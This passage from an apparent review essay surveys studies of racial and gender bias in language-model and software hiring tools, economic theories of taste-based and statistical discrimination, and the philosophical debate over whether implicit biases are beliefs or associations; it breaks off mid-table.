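*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reached a similar result for pain treatment. It tested 24 configurations of 17 models on patients who differed only in race and sex. In the main panel, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The differences between models were far larger. The same white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. But an earlier part of the study could not rule out racial differences of about 20 points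 in opioid decisions, so its null result is weak evidence on that question.

### Differences in summaries and pay

A model can treat two names alike in its final answer but differently in the text a recruiter reads. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of synthetic résumés. In each summary, three sentences reported facts from the résumé and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Each résumé appeared under eight names, covering four racial groups and two genders.

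Changing the applicant's name hardly changed the facts in the assessments or their average tone. The differences appeared in a minority of assessments, mostly from the three open models. For the same chief executive application, one model credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, and with "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when it was a Black man's. The second wording makes the applicant sound as if they have already done the job.

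Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants from 1 to 10, and counted how often a change of name would move an applicant across a cut-off. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the share of version pairs with opposite outcomes is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

With a cut-off of 6, the average flip rates were:

| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
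|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the original résumé, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, that pattern almost disappeared, but individual scores became less stable, which an audit of group averages would miss. But the practical danger seems smaller than the middle row suggests, because a recruiter would normally see the full summary, and with one of the two judges the full summary produced fewer flips than the résumé did.

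Much of the instability appeared even when the name stayed the same. Of the cases with large differences between names, 72 to 88 percent also changed substantially when the researchers reran the same name with a different random seed. Still, large differences were usually more common between names from different racial groups than between names from the same group. Since no group consistently gained or lost, an opinion about a group would poorly explain most of these flips. It seems more likely that changing the name disturbs decisions that were already close.

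The gender gap in salary estimates is more consistent in direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases. Each model estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by about 1 to 2.8 percent. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

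The men's and women's versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. To separate the effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptions. For a DeepSeek model in the role of ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate by 1.47 percent and the masculine description raised it by 1.03 percent, which together make up the full gap of 2.50 percent. The masculine description raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. Part of the gap therefore came from how the résumés described the applicants, which an employer might defend as relevant to the job.

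Gerszberg and colleagues found that most of their models also offered women less pay, even though these models tended to rate women as better qualified and hire them more often. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar overall. A single general estimate of women's ability would not easily explain both results. A model might have learned separately that employers should welcome female applicants and that women earn less, but these experiments do not test that.

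### Cues that remain when the name is gone

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to prevent bias. They took 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. For example, one applicant might speak Mandarin and Hokkien, and another might volunteer at a mosque.

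Models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from details in the résumés. They inferred ethnicity from languages, and gender mostly from activities and hobbies. Across eighteen models, résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did best, and those with Malay or Indian markers did worst.

Some of the group rankings depended on how the models evaluated the résumés. When models scored résumés separately, men scored higher than women in all four ethnic groups. When models chose between each résumé and a version with no personal details, Indian and Malay women did better than the men of their groups. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the disparities, which rose slightly on average.

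A robotics club may suggest technical ability as well as gender, so not every difference here is a response to group membership. To address this, Tan and colleagues ran a separate test in which they changed only the languages, and the Chinese version still won most often in all four models. None of the advertisements required a language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model or a recruiter could treat Mandarin as useful with customers. The result shows that the cues remain after names are removed, but not why the models respond to them.

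Language models can also add such cues when they write résumés. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers told the model that the applicant was a man or a woman, chosen at random. After they removed direct references to gender from the résumés, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81 percent of the time.

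When models screened applicants, the average gender gap was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulated from résumé writing to screening and also affected recommended pay. This randomised experiment differs from a name swap because gender could change the contents of the résumé before screening.

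### Software that screened real applicants

The experiments above all used invented applications or reworked résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million real applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software came from a company called pymetrics and was not a language model. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a statistical model then either recommended them for the position or did not. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model.

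American regulators use a rule of thumb for "adverse impact", a large difference in outcomes between groups. They compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

A statistically significant ratio below 0.8 between two groups' recommendation rates calls for scrutiny. Across all the pymetrics positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold.

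Adverse impact does appear in individual positions. About 11 percent of the positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5 and 15 percent. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in those positions, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed.

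Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 70 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers to both kinds of job, the tool recommends 50 percent of each group overall, even though the recommendation rate for Black applicants in finance is 0.6 times the rate for white applicants.

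In the pymetrics data, dilution seems to have mattered more than this kind of cancelling. Only 0.5 percent of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, too few to offset the others. Combining the positions that had large gaps with the many that had small ones kept the overall ratio above 0.8, which removed the legal warning sign but left a gap of almost 6 points.

#### Why this is not a matched-pair result

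The two rates came from different people, who may have applied for different jobs and played the games differently. Only about 40 percent stated their race. No one took a single application and changed the group marker.

Such a correspondence study would have found no gap for any position, including those with the worst adverse impact. The models scored only the gameplay, so if an experimenter copied an applicant's results and changed the stated race, the score would stay the same. The disparity arises because features of the gameplay correlate with race and act as proxies for it.

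Each model learned to distinguish at least fifty current employees from random profiles in the company's database. If an employer's staff came mostly from one group, the model might favour habits of play that are more common in that group, even though pymetrics tried to remove disparities between groups. This could happen without anyone holding an opinion about race. The data do not show whether those habits predict good work, which matters in judging whether the disparity was unfair.

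For the same reason, the 11 percent of positions here is not comparable to Kline and colleagues' finding that employers discriminated in at least 7 percent of jobs, although Bommasani and colleagues mention both. Kline and colleagues' figure concerns the effect of changing a name, whereas the 11 percent concerns unequal outcomes among real applicants.

Employers' decisions were also correlated because they shared one supplier. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them, more than expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' data, rejections across firms were close to independent. An applicant rejected by one company can try another, but this helps less when both companies use similar software than when human recruiters decide.

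American courts have not yet decided how discrimination law applies to such suppliers. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. Audits of other models cannot show whether it did, and a name-swap test of Workday's own software might miss disparities that arise through proxies.

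### How the findings fit together

Some of the disagreements remain when studies test the same model. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by about one point in Gao and colleagues' audit, but showed no reliable racial difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings and rankings. The two studies used different profiles and instructions, and asked for different kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues' audit also had 24,024 pairs for this model, enough to detect a difference of one decision in a hundred.

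The way an experiment signals gender can affect the result as much as what it asks the model to decide. GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often in Gao and colleagues' audit, but gave men higher salary estimates in Keita and colleagues' main experiment. When Keita and colleagues tested the cues separately, masculine descriptions raised this model's estimates, but the line giving a male name did not. For the DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter, the male name line did raise the estimates, so in that case it probably also matters whether the question is about hiring or pay.

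The best-supported finding is that recent models judging one applicant at a time do not reproduce the penalty for Black names found in the United States. None of Gao and colleagues' thirteen later models showed it, and neither did the five in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit. Any difference usually favours Black applicants, and it can be larger than in these two audits. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. This evidence mainly concerns American names, and Tan and colleagues' results for Malay and Indian applicants are a good reason not to extend it to every group or cue.

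Language models also often favour women in hiring decisions. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) had 22 models choose between a man and a woman with equivalent CVs, swapping the names to balance the comparison, and all 22 favoured women. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports higher ratings for women and people of colour than for white men. I still think this pattern is less well established than the absence of a penalty for Black names, because Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gender difference and Tan and colleagues found higher scores for men. The higher pay estimates for men recur in two studies, but mostly with older models, and partly because of wording.

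An average gap near zero is not a reliable sign that a system treats groups alike. Such averages hid differences between occupations in the résumé-writing experiment and between positions in the pymetrics data, much as the average gender gap hid differences between large employers. There is not yet good evidence from hiring that racial and gender preferences shift together, or that ranking applicants side by side reverses the bias.

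## The view that deciders act on ordinary preferences and beliefs

Economists usually explain discrimination, like other hiring decisions, by what the employer wants and believes, without assuming a special implicit mental state. On this view, a recruiter who passes over a résumé with a Black-sounding name either would rather not deal with Black applicants or expects them to do the job less well.

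### A taste for discrimination

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957 that some employers have a "taste for discrimination". The encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* describes this as being willing to "pay", or give up resources, to avoid employing or working with members of a group. Suppose an employer acts as if a Black worker cost $2 an hour more than the actual wage. Given two equally productive workers, this employer will hire a white worker at $21 an hour over a Black worker at $20, but will hire the Black worker if the white worker's wage is $23. The $2 measures the strength of the taste, and the theory's testable prediction is that the employer will switch when the wage difference exceeds that amount.

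The taste costs the employer money too, as Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* points out, because avoiding Black staff means paying more for white staff. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) explains that in a competitive market, employers with less of this taste have lower costs and should eventually drive the others out of business. Kline and colleagues' finding that racial gaps were smaller at firms with higher profits per employee fits this prediction, but the lack of any decline in the American gap over 25 years does not fit it well.

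### Judging individuals by group averages

In the early 1970s, the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow argued that employers might treat groups differently without any such taste. An employer who cares only about productivity can't observe it directly and has to estimate it from imperfect information, such as a test score or a résumé. Group membership then becomes one more piece of information. Economists call this statistical discrimination. In Phelps's model, as Aigner and Cain present it, the employer's best estimate is

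$$\text{estimate} = (1-g) \times \text{group mean} + g \times \text{individual score}$$

where *g* is the reliability of the score, the share of its variation that reflects real differences in ability rather than error. With a perfect test, *g* is 1 and the group drops out. With a worthless test, *g* is 0 and the employer treats everyone as average for their group.

Suppose *g* is 0.6, two applicants both score 60, and the employer believes that group A averages 50 and group B averages 46. The estimates are

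$$A: \; 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 60 = 56 \qquad B: \; 0.4 \times 46 + 0.6 \times 60 = 54.4$$

If the employer interviews only people whose estimate is at least 55, the applicant from A gets an interview and the equally qualified applicant from B does not. Someone from A needs a score of about 58.3 to get an interview, and someone from B needs 61. A better test would reduce the difference. With *g* at 0.9, the estimates are 59 and 58.6, and both applicants get interviews.

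This is an intentional explanation because it cites the employer's desire for productive staff and belief that the groups differ, but the employer need not aim to disadvantage anyone. The employer also need not do any arithmetic, because a rough impression that people from one group tend to perform worse would have the same effect.

A gap can arise even if the employer believes that both groups have the same average. Aigner and Cain note that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Suppose both groups average 50, but *g* is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. An applicant who scores 60 is then estimated at 56 if from A and 54 if from B, while one who scores 40 is estimated at 44 if from A and 46 if from B. High scorers from B therefore get lower estimates than A applicants with the same score, and low scorers get higher ones. Aigner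 and Cain don't count this as economic discrimination against a group, because both groups receive the same average pay. But an employer who interviews only people with estimates above 55 would require a score above 62.5 from B and 58.3 from A.

In Phelps's version the group difference is a given, but in Arrow's, employers' expectations can create it. If employers expect little of a group, its members may see little point in training for jobs they are unlikely to get, and so the expectation comes true.

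### When the believed averages are false

Phelps's formula applies whether the employer's beliefs about group averages are true or false. Aigner and Cain doubted that false beliefs mattered much, because an employer who underrates a group loses good workers to competitors and, unlike an employer with a taste for discrimination, gets no satisfaction in return. They acknowledged that this argument fails if all employers make the same mistake. Employers also rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so they get little feedback on their mistakes.

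In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) found that economists had mostly ignored the possibility that false beliefs cause discrimination. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018, 49 tested whether tastes or beliefs were responsible, but only 7 tested whether the beliefs were false.

The omission matters because different combinations of tastes and beliefs can produce identical decisions. A second employer might correctly believe that both groups average 50, but dislike group B and demand an estimate of 56.6 from its members instead of 55. This employer would require a score of 61 from group B, just as the first employer does, so a correspondence study could not tell the two apart. A researcher who then learned that the groups have equal averages, and assumed that employers know this, would wrongly attribute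 a taste to the first employer.

To separate the two, Bohren and colleagues set up a small online labour market. They had 589 workers from the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers and stated the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave age, gender and nationality, along with details such as a favourite film. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each correct answer, minus the wage. Afterwards, the employers estimated each group's average score.

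| Comparison | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian minus American | +2.14 | −0.65 ns | +2.72 |
| Men minus women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Younger minus older | +0.54 ns | +0.37 ns | +1.84 |

(Here too, "ns" marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

Employers offered Indian workers more because they wrongly expected them to do better, and offered women only a little less because they underestimated the gender difference. Someone who saw only the wages and actual scores would infer a preference for Indian workers and a prejudice against men, but these mistaken beliefs explain the offers without either. In all three rows, the wage gap is smaller than the believed gap. For nationality, Bohren and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gaps as slight prejudice against Indians, but cautious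 employers who adjust their offers by less than their beliefs would justify could produce the same pattern without prejudice.

Employers might have invented these beliefs to justify offers they had already made. Bohren and colleagues checked this by paying half of the employers for accurate estimates, and both halves gave nearly the same estimates. But an employer's belief about a group correlated at only 0.10 to 0.15 with that employer's offers to its members. The beliefs account well for the average gaps, but much less well for individual employers' offers.

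### Correcting the beliefs

Bohren and colleagues then told every employer the groups' true averages and had them make offers to ten more workers. The gaps between groups should move toward the true differences if they came from false beliefs, but should change little if employers had used those beliefs to hide dislike.

The premium for Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The gap between men and women widened from 1.05 cents to about 1.7, because the employers had been underestimating it. This widening was only marginally significant in the simplest analysis but clearer in comparisons of offers by the same employer. Employers who just wanted to look unprejudiced would have narrowed both gaps, so this is good evidence that beliefs affected the offers.

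The correction was incomplete, though. Employers still offered Indian workers a premium of about a cent, although the true averages gave no reason for one. Perhaps the employers only half believed the figures, but it is hard to tell because Bohren and colleagues didn't measure beliefs again. The experiment also had no comparison group that made the later offers without the information. And because the employers never met the workers, dislike had less opportunity to affect their offers than it would in a real workplace.

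### How much of the file gets read

Beliefs about a group can also affect a decision earlier, by determining how much the employer reads. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014) start from the fact that reading takes effort and is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. The employer in the earlier example believes that group B averages 46 and the other group 50. With a cut-off of 55, applicants from B seem further from passing, so reading their files is less likely to be worth the effort. With a cut-off of 40, the employer would accept applicants from either group unread, but bad news is more likely to change the decision about an applicant from B. The same low opinion of B should therefore lead the employer to read B's files less in a selective market and more in a lenient one.

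Bartoš and colleagues tested this by putting links in emails to employers and landlords and recording who clicked. Applicants in the Czech Republic had a majority-group, Vietnamese or Roma name, and those in Germany had a German or Turkish name. The rental figures below are for the 762 landlords who received a link to the applicant's personal website.

| Market | Name | Opened the link | Invited |
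|---|---|---|---|
| Czech rentals (762) | Majority | 33% | 72% |
| | Vietnamese or Roma | 41% | 49% |
| Czech jobs (274) | Majority | 63% | 14% |
| | Vietnamese | 47% | 5% |
| | Roma | 66% | 8% |
| German jobs (745) | Majority | 81% | not measured |
| | Turkish | 75% | not measured |

As predicted, landlords read more about minority applicants, and employers generally read less. In the German experiment, the résumé link led to an error message, so an employer who wanted the résumé had to ask for it again. Employers did so for 31 percent of applicants with German names and 19 percent of those with Turkish names. Mentioning 18 months of job-hunting also reduced attention, whatever the name. This suggests that employers respond to signs of low quality in general, not only to ethnicity.

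The Roma job applicant doesn't fit the attention model, because employers opened his résumé as often as the majority applicant's, although they seem to have invited him less often. Landlords and employers also differ in more than selectivity, since a landlord may care about different qualities or have more to lose from a bad choice. Bartoš and colleagues surveyed decision-makers and found that both landlords and recruitment managers expected to be less satisfied with minority applicants, which supports the assumption that deciders in both markets have a low opinion of these applicants. But expected satisfaction can reflect dislike as well as a belief about ability. The attention model counts both as the applicant's "quality", so its success does not show which of them causes the discrimination.

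The rental experiment also tested how landlords respond when they receive more information without having to look for it. When the email gave only a name, landlords invited 78 percent of majority applicants and 41 percent of minority applicants. Some emails added a sentence saying that the applicant was single, didn't smoke, had a steady job and had finished high school or college. Invitations to majority applicants hardly changed, while those to minority applicants rose by about 8 points with the high-school version and 15 with the college version, leaving a gap of 22 to 29 points.

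The narrowing suggests that landlords had been filling in missing facts from the name. The remaining gap could reflect a taste or a belief about something the sentence did not cover, such as noise or the neighbours' reaction. Bohren and colleagues show that adding information isolates tastes only if it is more of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. The sentence about schooling and smoking does not meet that condition.

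### The proposal of implicit discrimination

Some economists doubt that tastes and beliefs explain all discrimination. Bertrand, Chugh and Mullainathan (2005), in *Implicit Discrimination*, argue that both standard theories treat discrimination as a conscious choice, although it is sometimes unintended and outside the decider's awareness. They say implicit attitudes had little to do with some discrimination, such as the openly discriminatory job advertisements that American employers published before 1964.

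According to psychological research, implicit discrimination is more likely under three conditions: inattention, time pressure or other mental load, and ambiguity about the right answer. Résumé screening often involves all three, because recruiters have to sort a thick pile quickly, often between other tasks, and have no formula for who is good enough. The gap should therefore shrink if recruiters have more time or score each résumé against specific criteria. Recruiters might even welcome such changes, since their decisions would come closer to what they say they want.

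In a pilot study, Bertrand and colleagues had 115 people, mostly undergraduates, choose the 15 best of 50 résumés with randomly assigned names. Those who said afterwards that they had felt rushed chose fewer applicants with Black-sounding names. Participants who more strongly associated Black people with low intelligence on the Implicit Association Test also tended to choose fewer of these applicants, especially if they had felt rushed. Participants' stated views of African Americans did not predict their choices.

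These results are only suggestive. There was no discrimination on average, and the researchers did not assign anyone to hurry. People who feel rushed may differ from others in many ways.

A larger problem is that statistical discrimination also predicts that haste will widen the gap between groups. A hurried recruiter takes in less of the file, so the information about the individual is less reliable and the group average gets more weight. If *g* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the difference between the two estimates grows from 1.6 points to 2.8, with no change in belief. Ambiguous information has the same effect. Bertrand and colleagues also suggest moving the cue to the end of the résumé, as when only the father's name at the bottom reveals an Indian applicant's caste. The attention model predicts that this would help, because the employer would already have read the rest.

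The reversal between jobs and rentals is harder to explain by simple aversion. A low opinion of a group that leads to less reading in one market and more in the other is acting like a belief, because its effect depends on the decider's aims. In a 2013 version of their paper, Bartoš and colleagues concluded that unconscious inattention to minorities could not explain the reversal. In the 2014 version they are more cautious, and allow that people might follow automatic habits they first learned because those habits worked. Beliefs and aims would then explain where the habit came from, but a recruiter might not consult them when choosing which résumé to open.

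The economists' view therefore explains a good deal without assuming an implicit state. The most convincing case is Bohren and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers measured beliefs and then changed them. The view is less secure for real employers and landlords, because researchers mostly infer their tastes from the gap that other factors leave unexplained. To test the implicit account against it, an experimenter could measure what recruiters expect of each group, randomly assign some of them to hurry, and check that all of them had taken in the same facts about the applicants. If the hurried recruiters still chose fewer Black applicants than the unhurried ones did, the reason could not be that they had missed information.

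## The dispute over whether implicit biases are beliefs or associations

If ordinary tastes and beliefs do not explain all discrimination, something else must lead a recruiter with egalitarian views to pass over the second résumé. Philosophers disagree about what it is. Frankish's *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a typical case in which Jo sincerely says that Black people are no less trustworthy than white people, but behaves in many different situations as if they were less trustworthy. She may have an unconscious belief that contradicts what she says, or she may have an association, a learned link that makes the thought of one thing call up another, as "salt" calls up "pepper". Good evidence might change a belief, but if Jo's bias is an association, she could accept the evidence and still trust Black people less.

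### The argument for unconscious beliefs

Most psychologists who study implicit bias assume that it consists of associations. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, replies that "association" can mean a way of learning, a structure in memory, or a habit of moving from one thought to another, and that these need not go together. For example, someone who usually goes to the pub at ten may think "it's ten o'clock" and then "I should go to the pub". Only habit connects these thoughts, but each is a complete thought and not just a link between ideas. So even if someone picked up a bias through years of exposure to stereotypes, the bias could still be a belief.

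An association between "Black man" and "dangerous" makes one idea bring up the other, but it doesn't represent how the two are related, so it can't be true or false. The belief that Black men are dangerous does represent this. Philosophers say that it has propositional structure, and it can therefore serve as a premise in reasoning. Mandelbaum's argument runs as follows:

1. If an implicit bias is only an association, just two things can change it directly. One is extinction, in which one idea keeps turning up without the other until the link fades. The other is counter-conditioning, in which it keeps turning up with something of the opposite emotional value.
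2. Arguments and logical inferences also change implicit biases.
3. Implicit biases are therefore not just associations.
4. They respond to evidence and combine with desires much as beliefs do, so they are probably unconscious beliefs.

The claim that advice doesn't change associations rests on everyday cases. If you associate ten o'clock with beer, sound advice against drinking then won't stop you from thinking of beer at ten. Mandelbaum cares more about denying that implicit biases are associations than about calling them "beliefs", and invites readers with a stricter idea of belief to call them "structured thoughts".

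### Experiments on inference and argument

The claim that inference changes implicit attitudes rests partly on a 2005 experiment by Gawronski, Walther and Blank. They showed people a photograph of a stranger along with statements that were either all good or all bad. They then introduced a second stranger and said whether the first liked or disliked the second. They measured implicit attitudes with a priming test, which records how briefly seeing a face affects the way people sort words into good and bad.

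| What participants learned | Predicted attitude to X if associations add up | Predicted attitude to X if people infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good person likes X | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| A bad person likes X | About neutral | Negative | Negative |
| A bad person dislikes X | Very negative | Positive | Positive |

The last row follows the maxim that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. If good counts as +1 and bad as −1, associations should add, giving −1 + −1 = −2, but people's attitudes fit multiplication instead, −1 × −1 = +1. Mandelbaum points out that a defender of associations can't explain this by saying the mind inhibits the bad reaction to X, because that would leave X neutral, not liked.

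The pattern disappeared, though, in a second experiment where participants learned who liked whom before they learned whether the first stranger was good or bad. Mandelbaum replies that the reversal still needs explaining wherever it occurs. That is fair, but the order effect suggests an explanation that doesn't require unconscious beliefs. On hearing that a nasty person disliked X, participants may have consciously concluded that X was probably all right, and stored only the good feeling. The attitude could then still be an association, even though an inference produced it.

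A similar doubt applies to the experiments on argument strength. Briñol, Petty and McCaslin (2009) had people read arguments for hiring more Black professors at their university. The benefits described in the strong arguments were better teaching at no extra cost and classes a quarter smaller, while those in the weak ones were a trendy image for the university and more time for its current professors to spend on themselves. Both texts mentioned African American professors equally often and in favourable terms, so merely pairing the group with positive words should have had much the same effect in each case. But readers of the strong arguments later showed more positive attitudes toward Black people on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) than readers of the weak ones. Strong and weak arguments for eating vegetables produced the same pattern.

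Madva points out that Briñol and colleagues did not conclude that implicit attitudes follow arguments. In a follow-up, they asked participants to list their thoughts, and the balance of favourable over unfavourable thoughts accounted for the effect. On this reading, a strong argument makes people think many good things about Black professors, and the repetition strengthens a favourable association. Madva compares this to lowering someone's blood pressure reading by persuading them to stand up, which would not show that blood pressure responds to arguments.

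Sechrist and Stangor (2001) tested the effect of other people's opinions. They used a questionnaire to divide white students into more and less prejudiced groups, then told half of each group that 81 percent of their fellow students agreed with them and the other half that most disagreed. Each student then chose a seat in a waiting room where a Black person was sitting. Students who thought they were in the majority sat farther from that person if they were more prejudiced and closer if they were less prejudiced. Mandelbaum treats the opinions of peers as evidence to which an unconscious belief responds. But hearing that others agree may simply make people more willing to act on views they already admit to, and people can choose where to sit. A timed word test, in which the more prejudiced students responded faster to stereotypes after hearing that others agreed, supports Mandelbaum's view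 better.

### Rapid learning and rapid revision

If implicit attitudes depend on repeated pairing, they should form slowly. Gregg and colleagues (2006) invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. One group of participants saw 240 pairings of the tribes' names with words such as "barbaric" and "benevolent". They asked another group only to suppose that one tribe was savage and the other peaceful. Both groups then showed equally strong biases on an IAT. In a further experiment, the researchers told participants who had only supposed this that two more tribes were equivalent to the first two, and these participants showed an equally strong bias about the new tribes.

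Gregg and colleagues also tried to undo the bias. New pairings in the opposite direction had no effect, while asking participants to suppose that the tribes' characters were reversed weakened the bias without removing it. These results are a serious problem for the view that only repetition matters. They don't quite fit a belief either, because a request to suppose something is no evidence that it is true, and if one supposition was enough to create the bias, the opposite one should have reversed it.

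Mandelbaum answers that a state can be stubborn and irrational and still be a belief. In other work, Mandelbaum defends a theory inspired by Spinoza, on which people automatically believe whatever they think of and reject it only afterwards. On this theory, merely reading that dogs are made of paper would make you believe it for a moment. This would explain why supposing was enough, but it would also mean that believing something takes much less than most people think.

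Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson found an even faster change. Their participants read 100 good or 100 bad statements about an invented person, followed by one statement of the opposite kind. If they thought the last statement revealed a lot about the person's character, their implicit attitude switched at once to match it. This is hard to explain if implicit attitudes depend on the number of pairings. Rydell and colleagues had reported much slower change in 2007. Their participants formed explicit opinions of a man called Bob after 20 statements, but implicit ones only after about 100. The two results are compatible if one very revealing fact can change an implicit attitude as much as many minor ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites more studies, from 2017 and 2018, in its discussion of whether implicit tests respond to persuasion and logic.

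Madva's explanation of the argument experiments could also apply to such cases. A shocking fact about someone arouses strong feelings, which might create a strong association in one step. To rule this out, an experimenter would need a fact that changes what people conclude about a person without changing how they feel while reading it.

### How Jo could hold two opposed beliefs

If implicit biases respond to evidence, it is puzzling that the evidence behind Jo's sincere opinion hasn't changed her implicit bias. Mandelbaum suggests that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, often with many copies of the same belief spread across them. An argument in a seminar may correct one copy but not the one that is active when Jo hires a builder. This would also explain how she can hold contradictory beliefs. But the account doesn't specify in advance which copies an argument will reach, so it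 is compatible with the argument changing the bias or failing to, which makes it harder to test.

Frankish explains the conflict by separating two levels. Jo has an unconscious belief that Black people are less trustworthy. When she tells herself the opposite, she may not be expressing a belief. Frankish thinks it likely that all beliefs are unconscious and that what we call conscious thoughts are images of speech. But by telling herself the opposite, she makes a commitment, and she then believes that she has made it. If she wants to keep her commitments, she has a motive to act fairly even though the biased belief remains.

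Suppose Jo must choose between two equally well-recommended builders: Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is Black. She wants an honest builder, and her biased belief inclines her toward Peter. She also wants to live up to her commitment, which inclines her to toss a coin. She will toss the coin only if the second desire is stronger. Frankish predicts that reminding her of her reasons for the commitment, or of the importance of integrity, should reduce her bias, and that encouraging her to trust her gut should increase it. These predictions are testable, but confirming them wouldn't be evidence that her bias is a belief rather than an association, since a determined person might restrain either.

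### Alief and the glass walkway

Some people act against their beliefs without seeming to have a contrary belief. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They believe it will hold, or they would stay off it. Yet some feel dizzy, and one woman clung to the side and to a guard's arm. These visitors aren't trying to deceive themselves or anyone else, haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, and don't secretly think it might break.

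Gendler concludes that they have a different kind of state, which she calls an alief. It combines a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (stepping back), and the sight of the canyon triggers all three together. An alief triggers behaviour directly, without the desire that a belief needs to lead to action. People who set their watches five minutes fast rely on the same mechanism, because the wrong time makes them hurry even when they remember that it is wrong. In a case like Jo's, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the content of the alief as "Black man! Scary! Avoid!" Gendler holds that changing an alief takes new habits, rather than the new evidence that would change a belief.

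Schwitzgebel objects that automatic reactions often respond to evidence. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love" may react differently to the next message without any practice. Considered judgments can also be slow to change when a person's politics depend on them. It is therefore hard to distinguish belief from alief by whether it responds to evidence.

The walkway also differs from Jo's case because visitors see a drop beneath them, whereas nothing about Paul looks dishonest. Jo must have learned to connect his group with dishonesty, and the dispute is over whether she learned an association or a belief. The walkway is good evidence that a state can conflict with a belief without being a belief itself, but it doesn't show whether Jo's bias is such a state.

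### Experiments on negation

Madva gives a more precise reason for denying that implicit attitudes are beliefs, which is that they are not sensitive to logical form. A belief must distinguish a claim from its negation and respond similarly to two wordings of the same claim. Madva thinks implicit attitudes do neither, and respond only to what people see, hear or think of together, and in what order.

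An early experiment seemed to count against this. Kawakami and colleagues (2000) trained people to press "no" when a Black face appeared with a stereotypical word such as "athletic", and "yes" when a white face appeared with such a word. After hundreds of trials, they showed no bias on one measure. But the training combined two tasks, rejecting stereotypes and affirming their opposites. Gawronski and colleagues (2008) gave these tasks to separate groups.

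| Task | Effect on bias if logic matters | Effect on bias if only pairing matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
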